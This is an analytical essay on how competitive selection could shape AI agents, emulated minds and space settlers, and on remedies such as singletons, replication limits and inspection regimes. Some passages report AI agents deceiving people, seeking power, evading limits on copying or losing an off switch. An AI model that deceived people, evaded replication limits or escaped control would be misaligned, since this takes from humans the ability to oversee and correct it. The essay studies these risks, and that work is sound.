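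Competitors could more easily keep a promise to slow down together if somebody could enforce it. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump that calls for internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, and Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI. The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but that agreement doesn't cover the pace of development. An explicit deal between the companies could also run into competition law, since a group of sellers who agree to delay better products looks much like a cartel.

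When Anthropic's shares began trading in November, Amodei vowed not to compromise on safety. Outside evaluators working inside the company might be able to tell whether he keeps that promise, but they can't fine Anthropic if he breaks it, or stop a rival from taking the company's customers if he keeps it.

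## Which values survive when agents compete to grow

A fish farmer chooses to disconnect his filter, and a contract or a court could lead him to choose differently. Selection works even if nobody changes their behaviour. The Saver and Spender families started with equal fortunes, and the Savers ended up far richer simply because they reinvested more of their income.

Suppose each agent earns a yearly return r on its wealth. An agent that spends a share s of its income on other ends, such as art or an ill uncle, reinvests the rest, so its wealth grows at the rate

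r(1 − s)

Its rival starts out equally rich, spends nothing and grows at r. After t years, the spender has e^(−r·s·t) times as much as the rival. The spender's share of their combined wealth falls to 1% when this ratio is 1 to 99, which takes

t = ln 99/(r·s)

years, and ln 99 is about 4.6. At a return of 100% a year, close to the recent growth rate of the world's AI computing power, an agent that spends 10% of its income falls to 1% of the total in about 46 years. At 3%, it takes about 1,530 years.

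| Share of income spent | Years to fall to 1% of the total at r = 100% | Years at r = 3% | Growth of combined wealth by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 | 306 | 5,000-fold |
| 10% | 46 | 1,530 | 5 × 10^19-fold |
| 1% | 460 | 15,300 | 10^199-fold |

The last column is the same for both returns, because a higher return speeds up growth and the loss of share equally. The spender also gets richer the whole time. When the 10% spender is down to 1% of the total, it owns nearly a billion billion times what it started with.

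Physical resources can't grow that much. The Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much energy as people use today. If wealth grew in step with energy use and stopped at that limit, an agent that spent 10% of its income would still own about 4% of the total, and one that spent 1% would own about 42%. Growth into unclaimed resources therefore removes most of a heavy spender's share long before it greatly reduces a light spender's.

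This protection disappears if wealth keeps changing hands after growth stops. Suppose the two agents rent all their land, and the leases come up for auction every year. The agent that spends nothing on anything but land can always bid a little more, so the spender loses land in absolute terms too. The spender also loses land if a stronger rival can take it.

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, distinguishes two outcomes for agents that still enjoy their lives. They may lose what they own and die out, or they may keep it and become an ever smaller part of a growing world. He calls even the milder outcome a disaster, because the faster-growing agents consume space, sunlight and matter that the others could have put to better use. But he accepts that joyless agents can do good on balance if they add more to the total than they take.

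Spending slows an agent's growth only if it doesn't raise the agent's return enough to make up for the expense. An agent that spends 10% of its income on leisure breaks even if the leisure raises its return by a ninth. If the leisure raises its return by more than that, the agent grows faster and selection will favour leisure.

### Bostrom's two scenarios

Bostrom describes two ways in which selection could keep producing complex, intelligent organisation and still remove everything that people value.

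Bostrom's first scenario begins with emulated minds, or ems. Engineers learn to split a mind into modules, such as one for arithmetic and one for language, and to connect modules from different minds. An em that seldom does its accounts can then rent an arithmetic module by the hour. Later it rents language too, and finally it pays a module to decide how it should live. Ems that go on doing everything themselves may enjoy it, but they are less efficient than ems that outsource, so their share of the economy shrinks. The result could be a rich and intricate society in which nobody is conscious. Bostrom compares its members to corporations, which people generally value only for what they do for people.

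He concedes that modules might work well only with others that fit them closely. If so, a bundle about as large as a human mind could remain the most efficient arrangement. But he sees no strong reason to count on this. Human minds suit the limits of human brains, which can't copy parts of themselves or send large amounts of data to one another.

In the second scenario, the workers are conscious but do nothing for its own sake. People like jokes, games, dancing and friendship because such tastes helped their ancestors survive and have children. In a future economy, the fittest worker might be one that never stops doing drab, repetitive work to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

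Fierce competition in nature has also produced birdsong and the peacock's tail. These are costly signals, which work because an unfit animal can't sustain them. Art and play might survive among ems for the same reason, though Bostrom doubts it. Many of nature's displays serve to attract mates, and ems don't need mates to reproduce. Ems could also prove their qualities with fewer resources by letting an auditor inspect them, much as banks ask a borrower for statements and ignore his watch. And some costly signals aren't worth having. For example, at the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl, in the American Northwest, rival chiefs publicly destroyed great quantities of wealth.

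Bostrom uses the two scenarios to weaken the belief that evolution leads somewhere good by default, and he doesn't predict either one. He argues that the long rise from microbes to people is weak evidence for that belief, because anyone who considers it must live on a planet where such a rise took place, even if it never happens on 99.9% of planets where life begins.

Selection for intelligence will preserve consciousness if every mind that can model the world and itself is conscious, but will tend to remove it if a more efficient design can do without it. Nobody knows which is true. Enjoyment looks less secure, because a worker might pursue its goals just as well without it. Hanson argues that ems would keep some leisure because rest makes people work better, but this applies only while ems still resemble people, and outsourcing would gradually end that resemblance.

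### Settlers who race for the next star

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) works out how selection would shape settlers who spread from star to star. A colony lands at an "oasis" (a star or other concentrated supply of resources), builds up its industry, and then launches seeds, which are probes that can each start a new colony. Most seeds break down or hit something on the way.

Hanson assumes that settlers differ in their values and that colonies decide for themselves. He also assumes that whoever reaches a place first owns it, because claims are hard to enforce against seeds that travel at a large fraction of the speed of light.

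Suppose a colony launches 1,000 seeds and one in a hundred survives, which gives it ten successors. It needs only one to keep its line going, so it can trade the other nine for speed. It can launch earlier, when it has built fewer seeds, or it can make them fly faster and lose more of them to collisions. Colonies that do this pull ahead of those that don't, and their descendants can do it again. The process stops when nobody can go any faster without dying out. Hanson writes this condition as

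N/A = 1

where N is the number of seeds a colony launches and A is the number it must launch for one to survive. At the leading edge, each colony therefore has one successor on average. Settlers there may command the output of a whole star and still have no surplus, because they have turned all of it into speed.

*The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a later essay by Hanson for general readers, describes how settlers at the frontier would live. They spend little on luxuries, because the same resources could speed up their growth or travel, and they don't care what happens to an oasis after their seeds have left. Settlers who fall behind take wild risks to get back to the front, since those who give up too easily leave few descendants near it. Hanson thinks they could still find value and happiness in this life. His forecast looks a million years ahead, and he gives at least a 5% chance that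 his assumptions will fit at least 5% of our descendants well.

One of those assumptions is that no seed can reliably cross a million light-years in a single voyage. Settlement by short hops takes many generations, which gives selection time to work. *Space races* contrasts this with a model of long-range settlement, in which probes travel so far that there are only a few generations and internal competition might lead to different strategies.

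Settlers who care about something besides speed could also compete by putting off their other goals. They could burn fuel as recklessly as everyone else until no unclaimed star remained within reach, and only then start building good lives. Their probes would have to carry instructions for this stage, but a probe already needs a vast amount of technical knowledge, so the extra weight would hardly slow it down.

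Even a small difference in speed limits how much space the slower civilisation can reach first. Suppose two civilisations start ten light-years apart, and one spreads more slowly by a fraction ε. If we ignore the expansion of the universe, the slower one arrives first only inside a sphere with a radius of about 5/ε light-years.

| Speed disadvantage | Radius of the region the slower civilisation gets |
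|---|---|
| 1% | 500 light-years |
| One part in a million | 5 million light-years |
| One part in a trillion | 5 trillion light-years |

The real universe is expanding, so galaxies more than several billion light-years away are permanently out of reach. A civilisation that was slower by one part in a trillion would therefore get about half of everything, and one that was 1% slower would get a small patch of its own galaxy.

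The delay in the first two rows would come from refusing to burn fuel, while carrying a plan for later would cause a delay closer to the one in the third row. So in the selection formula, the agent that spends 10% of its income loses ground because it spends early, whatever it spends on. A patient agent can reinvest everything now and lose no ground to its rivals, whether it eventually wants cathedrals or warehouses. But waiting doesn't help the ill uncle, and a plan to be generous in a billion years works only if no descendant changes it before then.

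### Rivals that want growth for its own sake

*The strategy-stealing assumption*, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019), applies the same reasoning to AI. The assumption is that a group of people could match whatever an unaligned AI (one that doesn't pursue what people want) with similar resources could do to influence the distant future. They could do something analogous and gain about as much "flexible influence", or power that they can later use as they like. The name comes from game theory, where in some games a player can't be at a disadvantage because they could copy their opponent's winning strategy.

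Christiano begins with a world in which unaligned AI controls 1% of resources and people control the other 99%. Jessica Taylor had argued that if people split into 99 groups, each as effective as the AI at gaining influence, then by symmetry each group should end up with as much as the AI, and people would keep about 99% of the future.

A deal to expand slowly can work with a rival that wants resources in order to use them. The standard example is an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible. Suppose it splits 100 galaxies equally with a civilisation that wants happy lives. If both expand at full speed, each uses up 60% of its share and has 20 galaxies' worth left. If both agree to go slowly, each uses up 10% and has 45 left. Both would gain from the agreement, as the thousand owners on the lake would gain from filters, and they can avoid the waste if they find a way to enforce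 it.

A rival that wants only to spread as far and as fast as it can doesn't care how much of a galaxy is left after it moves on, so it loses nothing by burning all of it. Going slowly would mean giving up the only thing it wants, so no agreement to save fuel would make it better off, however well enforced.

Copying a competitor's strategy doesn't work either, so the strategy-stealing assumption fails here. A civilisation that burned every galaxy it reached would keep up, but it would use up the resources it wanted for happy lives. If it saved part of each galaxy for those lives, it would fall behind.

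How much the civilisation would lose by saving half of each galaxy depends on how much faster it could travel by burning the whole galaxy as fuel. If burning the other half makes the next voyage 1% faster, its growth-seeking rival gets almost all the galaxies. If the gain is one part in a trillion, the civilisation can save half of each galaxy and still claim about as many as its rival. Nobody has attempted the engineering that would determine the gain, so confidence in either outcome is misplaced.

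A growth-seeker might still bargain, because war destroys ships and fuel it could use to expand. It might respect a border that was easy to defend, or leave a neighbour alone in exchange for territory. But each transfer of territory would make the growth-seeker larger and the neighbour smaller, and the neighbour would have less to offer the next time.

Strategy stealing can also fail for more ordinary reasons. People who refuse to lie or to cause suffering can't copy a rival that does both, and they have to feed and protect their bodies, while an AI doesn't. In the discussion below Christiano's post, Wei Dai argued that people may also be unable to copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. Christiano thought that if AI systems cared more than people about the distant future, this would give the AI systems a one-time advantage without changing the basic dynamics. Dai replied that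 even a one-time advantage could make people lose much of the universe's potential value. Christiano himself worried that people might hand over their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

Dai's objection fits the selection formula well. Most people spend most of their income on themselves and other living people. That puts them among the heavy spenders in the first table, and their share can collapse against a rival that reinvests everything, long before anyone runs out of sunlight.

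### Whether AI systems and firms evolve

So far, we have assumed that agents keep their habits forever and pass them on to every copy. In general, selection requires that agents differ, that their copies inherit the differences, and that the differences affect how fast they grow. Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI systems will meet these conditions, and that competition between companies and between militaries will favour AI agents that replace people, deceive them and gain power.

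Sixteen years earlier, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, had warned against reasoning this way without asking how strong the selection is. He answered a claim by Perry Metzger that selection pressure exists wherever competitors with limited resources can pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky measured the pressure with Price's equation, which in its simplest form is

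change in the average trait = covariance of the trait with relative fitness

Fitness here means the rate at which an agent multiplies, and covariance measures how far two quantities vary together. Suppose half of a population spends 10% of its income and the other half spends nothing, so average spending is 5%. If the number of savers then grows by 100% and the number of spenders by 90%, spenders will make up 48.7% of the population and average spending will fall to 4.87%. If everyone had spent 5%, the covariance would have been zero and the average would have stayed at 5%, however fast they multiplied. The average would also have stayed at 5% if each new agent had picked its habits at random, because the equation in this form applies only to inherited traits.

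Yudkowsky thinks selection can't build up improvements in firms mainly because firms inherit too little from their parents. A company can spin off another, but it can't copy its chief executive, and the new firm soon develops a character of its own. If a firm's descendants hardly resemble it after about four generations, selection can't build on anything that happened earlier than that. DNA has an error rate of about one in a hundred million letters per generation, so a gene with a 3% advantage can spread through a population over 768 generations, and selection can then build on it.

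Bankruptcy does remove incompetent firms, but he compares this to longer-burning stars being more likely to be visible. A long-lived star doesn't pass its long life on to other stars. He thinks people designed nearly everything complicated in a company.

This argument is sound for firms that people run, but AI managers would weaken it. A company could put an exact copy of its managing AI in charge of every subsidiary, and the copies would share its habits as closely as cells share DNA. Firms would then pass on their habits far more reliably than they do now.

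Exact copying can also prevent selection. Yudkowsky discusses a proposal from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group, to encrypt the instructions inside self-copying machines so that a single error would make them unreadable. Every working machine would then carry the same instructions, leaving almost no variation for selection to act on. Similarly, if a developer runs a million copies of an honest AI model, the copies start out honest, and the copying itself won't produce more selfish variants.

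A reader commenting on the post explains why this isn't enough. Yudkowsky lists what selection needs to build complex new traits, such as an eye, but selection can do great damage without building anything. If one self-copying machine loses its off switch, its descendants can outnumber all the others after a single step of selection. The reader's other example is Hanson's settlers, among whom a type that was rare at the start can dominate the frontier without changing. The selection formula likewise needs only two types of agent and no mutation.

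Bostrom adds that error-free copying wouldn't keep agents the same for long. Agents learn, upgrade themselves and combine modules, with results nobody can fully predict. A society could prevent this only by banning nearly all experimentation, which he considers undesirable in itself. Besides, some people alive today would gladly give up leisure to make more copies of themselves, so the fast-growing type would exist from the start.

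Today's AI systems vary because developers release new versions and customers adapt them. Each new version inherits data, code and methods from versions that did well, and models that earn more get more chips. Generations are short because developers often replace their leading models.

People still choose which AI models to keep, so the process is closer to cattle breeding than to life in the wild. Farmers bred cows for milk and a calm temper, and developers favour models that customers will pay for and that don't embarrass the company. This can go wrong. When El and Zou trained models to win over an audience, the models became more deceptive. But developers can notice a bad trait and stop selecting for it. Selection for an AI's own growth would begin in earnest if agents earned money, kept it and paid for their own copies. Agents that spent less on anything else would then multiply faster,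 whether or not anyone liked the result.

### What competition has produced so far

Millidge accepts that AI agents may face this kind of competition but denies that it must leave the world uniform or cruel. In his December 2025 talk, he started with plankton. There are a great many species of plankton, even though they compete hard in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, conditions that might have let one perfect species replace all the others.

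He gives several reasons. Improving one ability usually brings diminishing returns, and an organism with a fixed supply of energy has to divert energy from one ability to improve another, so specialists do well. Each new species also creates an opportunity for others that can eat it or live off its waste. The more common a species becomes, the more its rivals and parasites gain by adapting to it, which reduces its advantage. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection. Something similar could happen among AI agents, since a hacker gains the most from studying the weaknesses of whichever model runs the most computers.

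The plankton example is good evidence against the view that a single type of agent will take over everything, but weaker evidence against the selection formula. Plankton species differ in how they grow but hardly at all in what they use their energy for, and none sets aside a tenth of it for something that doesn't help it reproduce.

Millidge's case for kindness avoids this problem, because he thinks kindness benefits those who have it. Friends help each other in bad times. Anger makes people punish cheats, and even envy is useful, because it keeps any one member of a group from becoming too powerful for the others to control. If such feelings cost an agent 10% of its income but raise its return by more than a ninth, agents with them will grow faster than agents without them.

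He lists conditions under which competition produces values like these, and he considers how AI agents might differ from people on each.

| Condition | How AI agents might differ from people |
|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | One agent might be stronger than all the others together |
| Gains from trade | Agents that each want only one thing have less to offer one another |
| Cheating is a real danger | Agents that can read each other's minds may not need values that guard against it |
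| Memory and reputation | They would probably remember far more |
| Communication | They could exchange mental states directly instead of talking |
| Limited computing power | They might calculate each time whether betrayal pays, instead of following a rule such as "don't steal" |

Some of these differences would make AI agents better at working together than people are. Millidge suggests that empires stopped growing because rulers had to rely on generals who might want the throne and officials who might keep the taxes. An AI could send a copy of itself instead. He imagines many minds joining into one, as single cells once joined into animals, and concedes that this might end in a singleton.

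He hopes that such a joint mind would have fairly attractive values, because nobody would join one that wanted only paperclips. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the talk objected that an agent that wants staples and has 1% of the bargaining power may still gain by merging into a mind that cares 99% about paperclips and 1% about staples. Such a merger gives agents weight according to their bargaining power, so people would have little weight if their work is worth little and they own a shrinking share of resources.

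Other commenters objected that AI agents could be loyal and fair to each other without including people. One compared them to corporations, which keep agreements and guard their reputations, though nobody cares about a corporation for its own sake and a world of only corporations would be dead. Bostrom used the same comparison for his society of mindless modules. Another commenter noted that goodwill developed among humans of similar power, and that humans' treatment of other species is not encouraging. Someone, apparently Millidge, agreed in a reply that the cooperation "doesn't have to involve humans".

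Rivalry among AIs is unlikely to make them care about people who can neither help nor harm them. But if they cared about people from the start, that concern could last a long time, provided it cost them little. An AI society that spent a thousandth of its income on people would lose only about 1% of the total to a rival that started out equally rich by the time the two were using all the Sun's energy. A thousandth of that economy would be billions of times larger than everything people have today.

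## What could stop the return to subsistence

Wei Dai's *Non-Malthusian Scenarios* tries to list every way Hanson's forecast of a subsistence future might fail. In Malthus's sequence, agents that earn more than they need multiply, the newcomers crowd a fixed resource, and income per head falls because output can't keep up. Each of Dai's six scenarios interrupts this sequence at some step.

| Scenario | What it interrupts | What would undo it |
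|---|---|---|
| A world government or superpower limits population everywhere | Multiplying | Agents that escape the limit |
| Strong defences let countries limit their own numbers and keep others out | Crowding by outsiders | An attack that gets through |
| Countries with too many people and too few machines lose power, so rulers limit births | Multiplying | Wars in which numbers decide |
| Economic growth never ends | The fall in income | Physical limits |
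| Ideas compete with children for people's time and money | Multiplying | People who resist the ideas |
| Disease, war or disaster keeps killing people | Crowding | A long quiet period |

Economic growth can outpace human births for centuries, but it would have difficulty outpacing the copying of software. Disasters can enrich the survivors, as the Black Death did, but few people would choose that remedy. Ideas that lead people to have fewer children can prevent the return to subsistence only if they keep persuading people who resisted earlier ones. A commenter on the list also pointed out that an idea has an advantage if the people who hold it have more children and pass it on to them.

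In the national power scenario, a ruler can limit the population, but this preserves little slack. In the valley with a crowding exponent of 0.5, 100 families leave 1,000 sacks after everyone has eaten, which is the largest possible surplus, while 400 families leave none. A ruler who wants to feed as many soldiers as possible will therefore stop the population at 100 families, and the soldiers will eat the surplus. Dai suggests that in peacetime the surplus could go to consumer goods, but that would last only while no neighbour spent its own peacetime surplus on weapons.

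### Limits on making copies

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, imagine that anyone could pour garden waste into a biochemical reactor and get a baby every few minutes. Some people would have far more children than they could support, welfare systems would soon go bankrupt, and governments would probably restrict births even where people now regard having children as a basic freedom. Shulman and Bostrom think similar rules could be acceptable for digital minds, meaning emulations and AI systems with their own interests.

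Anyone who creates a new mind might have to post a bond that covers its needs, or obtain one of a limited number of permits. A person who copies herself might also have to share her vote with the copies. If she made 99 copies, she and each copy would have a hundredth of a vote.

Without some limit, a basic income wouldn't last long. Suppose a country pays $20,000 a year to each of its million people, and a single digital mind with an equal claim starts to double every month. After 20 months, the same budget pays each claimant less than $10,000 a year, and after 24 months about $1,100.

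A bond would protect the budget but wouldn't stop wages from falling. Suppose a copy of the contract lawyer costs $5,000 a year to run, and the law requires her backer to deposit $100,000 at 5% interest, enough to pay for her upkeep if she finds no work. If she earns $7,000, he keeps $2,000 of her wage and also receives the interest, which he could have earned elsewhere. Making another copy therefore stays profitable until the wage falls to $5,000, as it would without a bond, and human lawyers can't live on that.

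A quota can keep the wage up by fixing the number of lawyers. If the wage stays at $20,000, each permit is worth $15,000 a year to its holder. The government could auction the permits and share out the money. If officials hand them out as favours, applicants will spend much of that value on lobbying. An illegal copy also brings in $15,000 a year, so the higher the quota keeps the wage, the greater the gain from evading it.

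A limit on replication fails if even a few agents evade it. If the limit keeps 99% of the population constant in number, but the other 1% evade it and double every year, the evaders will be the majority in less than seven years.

| Share that escapes the limit | Majority if it doubles every 20 years | Every year | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 133 years | 6.6 years | 7 months |
| One in 10,000 | 266 years | 13 years | 13 months |
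| One in a billion | 598 years | 30 years | 30 months |

Cutting the number of evaders by a factor of a hundred delays the return to subsistence by less than seven doublings of their population. Evaders do no lasting harm, however, if the authorities can stop them faster than they multiply. If evaders double every year, the authorities have to find and stop more than half of them every year, for as long as anyone can make copies.

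A commenter on Dai's list compared fast-replicating agents to cells in the human body. Most of our cells can divide, but they don't keep dividing until they run out of food. Chemical signals normally stop them, and the immune system kills most of those that continue. This gives some hope that replicating agents could be restrained too, though the body's controls sometimes fail and cancer still kills many people.

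Preventing software agents from replicating unchecked would require inspecting the computers they run on. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, argue that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can run a digital mind, including private machines. They suggest using a digital mind as an inspector, with source code that anyone could read. It would have full access to a computer, report only whether it had found a crime, and then erase its memories of the inspection. But Bostrom and Shulman concede that cryptography might make some things easier to hide.

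Anyone evading a limit on copies also needs chips, and a chip factory is much harder to hide than a program. The limit is therefore more practical while a few large factories make most of the chips. It will become harder to enforce if small, cheap machines can ever build computers from common materials.

Even a well-enforced limit on replication needs lasting political support, and digital minds might become the majority of voters. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that live well and want to preserve the rules, including when they design their successors. They acknowledge that designing minds to consent may be wrong, but note that programmers have to give a new mind some preferences anyway. The plan fails if those preferences change over generations, or if someone else can build minds with different preferences.

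### Why Bostrom wants a singleton

Bostrom thinks a ban on dangerous types of agent can only supplement other measures, since some people alive today would already put growth first. His main proposal is to change which agents prosper, by taxing those that care only about growth and subsidising those that live in ways people value.

Suppose two equally rich agents each earn 100 a year. One spends 10 on music and friends and reinvests 90, while the other reinvests everything. If the government takes 5 from the second and gives it to the first, both reinvest 95, and the first no longer falls behind.

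Bostrom gives several reasons to doubt that people who value such lives would pay for them without a subsidy. Powerful growth-seekers might steal from others or influence laws in their own favour, and values might change from one generation to the next. There is also a free-rider problem. A million people may all want happy minds to exist in the distant future, but each knows that a single contribution makes almost no difference, so they spend the money on something else.

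A single country can't safely adopt the tax on its own. Both of its agents now reinvest 95, while agents in a country that neither taxes nor spends reinvest 100. If the two countries start out equally rich and returns are 100% a year, the country with the tax falls to 1% of their combined wealth in about 92 years. Selection now acts between countries rather than between agents. A government that foresees this may abolish the subsidy long before then. Bostrom therefore concludes that only a singleton can control evolution.

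His definition of a singleton covers a democratic world government, a dictatorship, an overwhelmingly powerful machine and a stable alliance of leading powers. It even covers a moral code, if people everywhere followed it and it included provisions for its own enforcement. In the discussion *Robin Hanson on Carl Shulman's recent paper*, a commenter noted that a monopolies commission able to overcome any local challenge would also be a singleton.

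The conclusion is nearly true by definition, because almost any arrangement that kept all growth-seekers in check would count as a singleton. The conditions are still demanding. A singleton must have no outside rivals, and nobody inside it may be able to overturn its basic rules. It must also last as long as faster-growing agents are possible, which could be a very long time for digital minds. If they live a thousand times as fast as people, they would experience 80,000 years of politics during an eighty-year human life. Bostrom and Shulman point out that if wars and revolutions kept happening at their historical rate on that timescale, a person would have to survive an implausible number of them.

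Distance makes it harder for a singleton to enforce its laws, because a colony around another star can rebel long before anyone at home finds out. Bostrom suggests building settlers that want to obey the singleton's basic laws and make sure their descendants do too. The singleton could postpone settlement until it knew how to do this reliably.

Bostrom overstates what happens to a country that acts alone. The Sun's energy is limited, and if growth stops when the two countries are using all of it, the one with the tax still has about 17% of the total. That is a large loss but far from extinction, as long as its neighbour can't take the remaining share.

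### Agreements between rival powers

A stable alliance counts as a singleton, so several powers could together prevent the return to subsistence while keeping their separate governments. They would need to verify that nobody was cheating, but countries resist inspections partly because inspectors might learn military secrets.

Emulations could remove this obstacle. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, proposes joint inspection teams to which each power contributes copies of an emulation it trusts. The team runs inside an open-source program, and all the powers can check what its members see and hear. Any inspector can raise the alarm. The team's outgoing messages are public and too short to contain a hidden code, and the inspectors are regularly reset to an earlier saved state, so they forget what they saw.

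Inspections must also be frequent. A power that secretly doubles its numbers every month can go from 1% of the total to a majority in seven months, so a yearly inspection could come too late. Every power capable of rapid growth has to join the system, and the others together must be strong enough to stop any one that cheats. Shulman thinks the powers would have to set up the system before settlers scatter through space.

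Agents that value growth for its own sake would never want to sign an agreement to limit it. In a 2025 talk called *Can Goodness Compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith said that the usual answer is to prevent anyone from creating such agents, or at least to keep them from becoming powerful.

Carlsmith admits it is "a little cheat-sy" to choose, from all possible values, exactly those that no agreement can satisfy. Competition may never produce such an extreme agent. But he thinks agents would gain an advantage from valuing power even partly for its own sake, so the signatories would have to watch for milder cases too.

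If the powers fail to agree, they may fight. Bostrom doubts that this would be a war between agents that enjoy their lives and agents that don't, since each kind could ally with the other. If advanced minds can commit permanently to an alliance, some that enjoy life might exchange their support for lasting protection and end up on the winning side. He considers this route more damaging and riskier than creating a singleton peacefully.

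### Territory that nobody can take

Strong defences would let countries limit their populations without a world authority. In what is evidently his reply to *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, Hanson accepted that incomes might stay high in countries that did this. But the world's median person could still be poor, because most people would live in countries that let their populations grow. Dai answered that the global median could stay high if something else led a large majority of countries to limit population. Without strong defences, every country would have to agree to limit its population.

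The strength of the defences a country needs depends on how much richer its attacker is. For example, it might face a rival that has 99 times its resources and is willing to spend them all on one attack.

| What an attacker must spend to overcome $1 of defence | Share of its resources the country needs for defence |
|---|---|
| $10 | More than it has |
| $100 | 99% |
| $1,000 | 10% |
| $10,000 | 1% |

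If an attacker must spend $1,000 to overcome each dollar of defence, the country is safe and keeps most of its surplus. If the rival then grows ten times as rich, the country must spend 99% of its resources on defence, which leaves hardly any surplus. Any fixed advantage for the defender eventually fails unless the rival runs out of room to grow before the gap in wealth becomes too wide.

In the discussion of Carlsmith's talk, one commenter put the chance that defence has the advantage in space at about 80%. He therefore expected to lose only about 20% of the future's value by leaving growth-seekers alone. The main argument for a defensive advantage is that everything in space is far away and takes a lot of resources to reach in time, so whoever arrives first can hold a place with a small fraction of its resources. However, the most efficient giant structures might be easy targets because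 they couldn't dodge an attack.

Carlsmith is surprised that people are so confident about warfare in space. Nobody in the discussion backed either view with a detailed calculation, so the 80% is best read as an informed guess.

Weapons that destroy territory without capturing it are another worry. A comment on the talk mentions vacuum decay, a hypothetical process in which empty space collapses into a more stable state and the collapse spreads, destroying everything it reaches. If an agent with few resources could start this process, modest defences wouldn't help, and somebody would have to police all of space, which would again require a singleton.

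Defences also protect only what a country already holds. Bostrom notes that faster-growing agents will get to most unclaimed resources first. The country must still enforce its own limit on copying, because a single family of evaders can crowd it from within. Strong defences would also make it very hard for outsiders to help the victims of a cruel ruler.

### Clans that share their goals

Another way to reduce competition is to have fewer separate interests. Shulman mainly discusses superorganisms, groups of related ems that are each ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Such a group could save a worker's mind when she is rested and alert, then make a copy for each short task and delete it afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold for jobs that take less than an hour. The group could also test teaching methods on thousands of copies, keep the best pupils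 and delete the rest. Ems that cared about their own survival would refuse to live this way, and superorganisms could outbid them for computers.

A superorganism, a group of copies that all want the same thing, can also choose not to multiply. A self-interested lawyer who doesn't make another copy of herself leaves the opportunity to someone else, perhaps one of her existing copies. Copies that share a goal can limit their number, charge a high price and keep the profit without any help from the law. This works only while they continue to agree, so Shulman proposes having each copy work for a short time and then replacing it with a fresh one from the same saved state.

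But the group still has rivals, and it keeps its profit only until they can do the same work. Shulman expects that a group that fell behind might become unable to pay for its hardware. This pressure could force all the groups to accept risky changes to their own minds, even ones that might cause insanity or alter their values.

War could also favour superorganisms. Shulman imagines a first strike that would destroy the enemy, although retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. A superorganism would be more willing than people to launch such a strike, because it would see the losses as a temporary shortage of copies rather than a 90% chance of death.

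Hanson answered in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values work well in small groups and badly in large ones. A firm's staff share more aims than a nation's citizens do, and even people with identical aims can coordinate poorly. A clan that keeps restoring one saved mind also learns less. If one copy becomes good at tax law and another at patents, there may be no way to combine their skills in a single mind. Hanson thinks property rights, contracts and trade would provide most of the same benefits with fewer resources. He expects organisations to become somewhat larger, but to remain far smaller than the whole world.

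This is a good argument that one clan won't take over everything. But clans can keep a surplus as long as each trade has so few of them that none starts a price war. In the pricing simulations, language models were much less successful at keeping prices up once there were four or five of them, so this protection might disappear in law, for example, once a couple more clans had trained good lawyers.

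If agents merged completely, it would be less clear whose income to count. A commenter on Dai's list noted that by some measures humans are about as rich per cell as bacteria, to within a couple of orders of magnitude. We call people rich because we count by organism rather than by cell. Similarly, if a billion bodies shared one mind, it might not matter that each body received only enough to maintain it.

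Dai asked what would keep such minds from competing one another down to subsistence. One answer was that a large mind can grow without reproducing, and another was that selection is weaker at higher levels of organisation. Even if both are true, two enormous minds could still spend everything they have on weapons.

### The dangers of restricting competition

Someone with the power to stop others from growing can misuse it. Carlsmith compares this kind of control to the Greek myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. Carlsmith fears tyranny, but also a world that stops learning, settles into a single culture, or lets incompetent rulers shut out newcomers as guilds and monopolies do. People who call for more control tend to imagine the version they favour, and they may get a much worse one.

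Effective control might also be permanent. With loyal copies of a single em, a government could assign a police officer to every resident. Shulman points out that it could use them to uphold a liberal constitution or "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". In the past, dictatorships have often ended when the ruler died, the army changed sides or a neighbour invaded. A world government staffed by unchanging copies might never face any of these. If it had a 0.1% chance each year of turning into a tyranny, the cumulative chance would be about 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years.

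Hanson objects that restricting competition also removes the means of correcting mistakes. In *Don't Enslave Digital Minds*, he argues that people who want strict limits on reproduction accept cultural drift however much harm it does, and expect governments to manage it well. He thinks the most likely cure is an economy of digital minds that multiply freely and compete hard enough for healthy cultures to win. He says it looks "a lot like slavery" to force those minds to serve humans and keep human culture.

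But the cultures that win such a competition aren't necessarily good. A commenter on the post imagined an AI whose only goal was to clean houses. If all later minds inherited its values, the future might be full of clean houses with nobody in them.

Still, Hanson is right that a mistake is harder to notice when everyone follows the same policy. This is a strong objection to a government that decides how minds should live, but a weaker one to a government that only limits how fast they multiply. Under such a limit, thousands of cultures could exist and persuade each other's members to join them. Hanson would probably reply that cultures improve too slowly if none of them ever dies out.

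Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would need a good deal of restriction, at least on agents that value growth for its own sake. When a listener remarked that liberal democracies already place limited restrictions on capitalism, Carlsmith agreed that his view wasn't far from that.

A civilisation that limited its own growth might also be too weak to face one that hadn't. Carlsmith accepts that it would lose to fully grown, power-seeking aliens or become trapped in an arms race with them. He guesses life is so rare that nobody else is within reach. If he is wrong, the civilisation's survival would depend on how many resources it needed to defend itself against attackers that might have been growing for millions of years.
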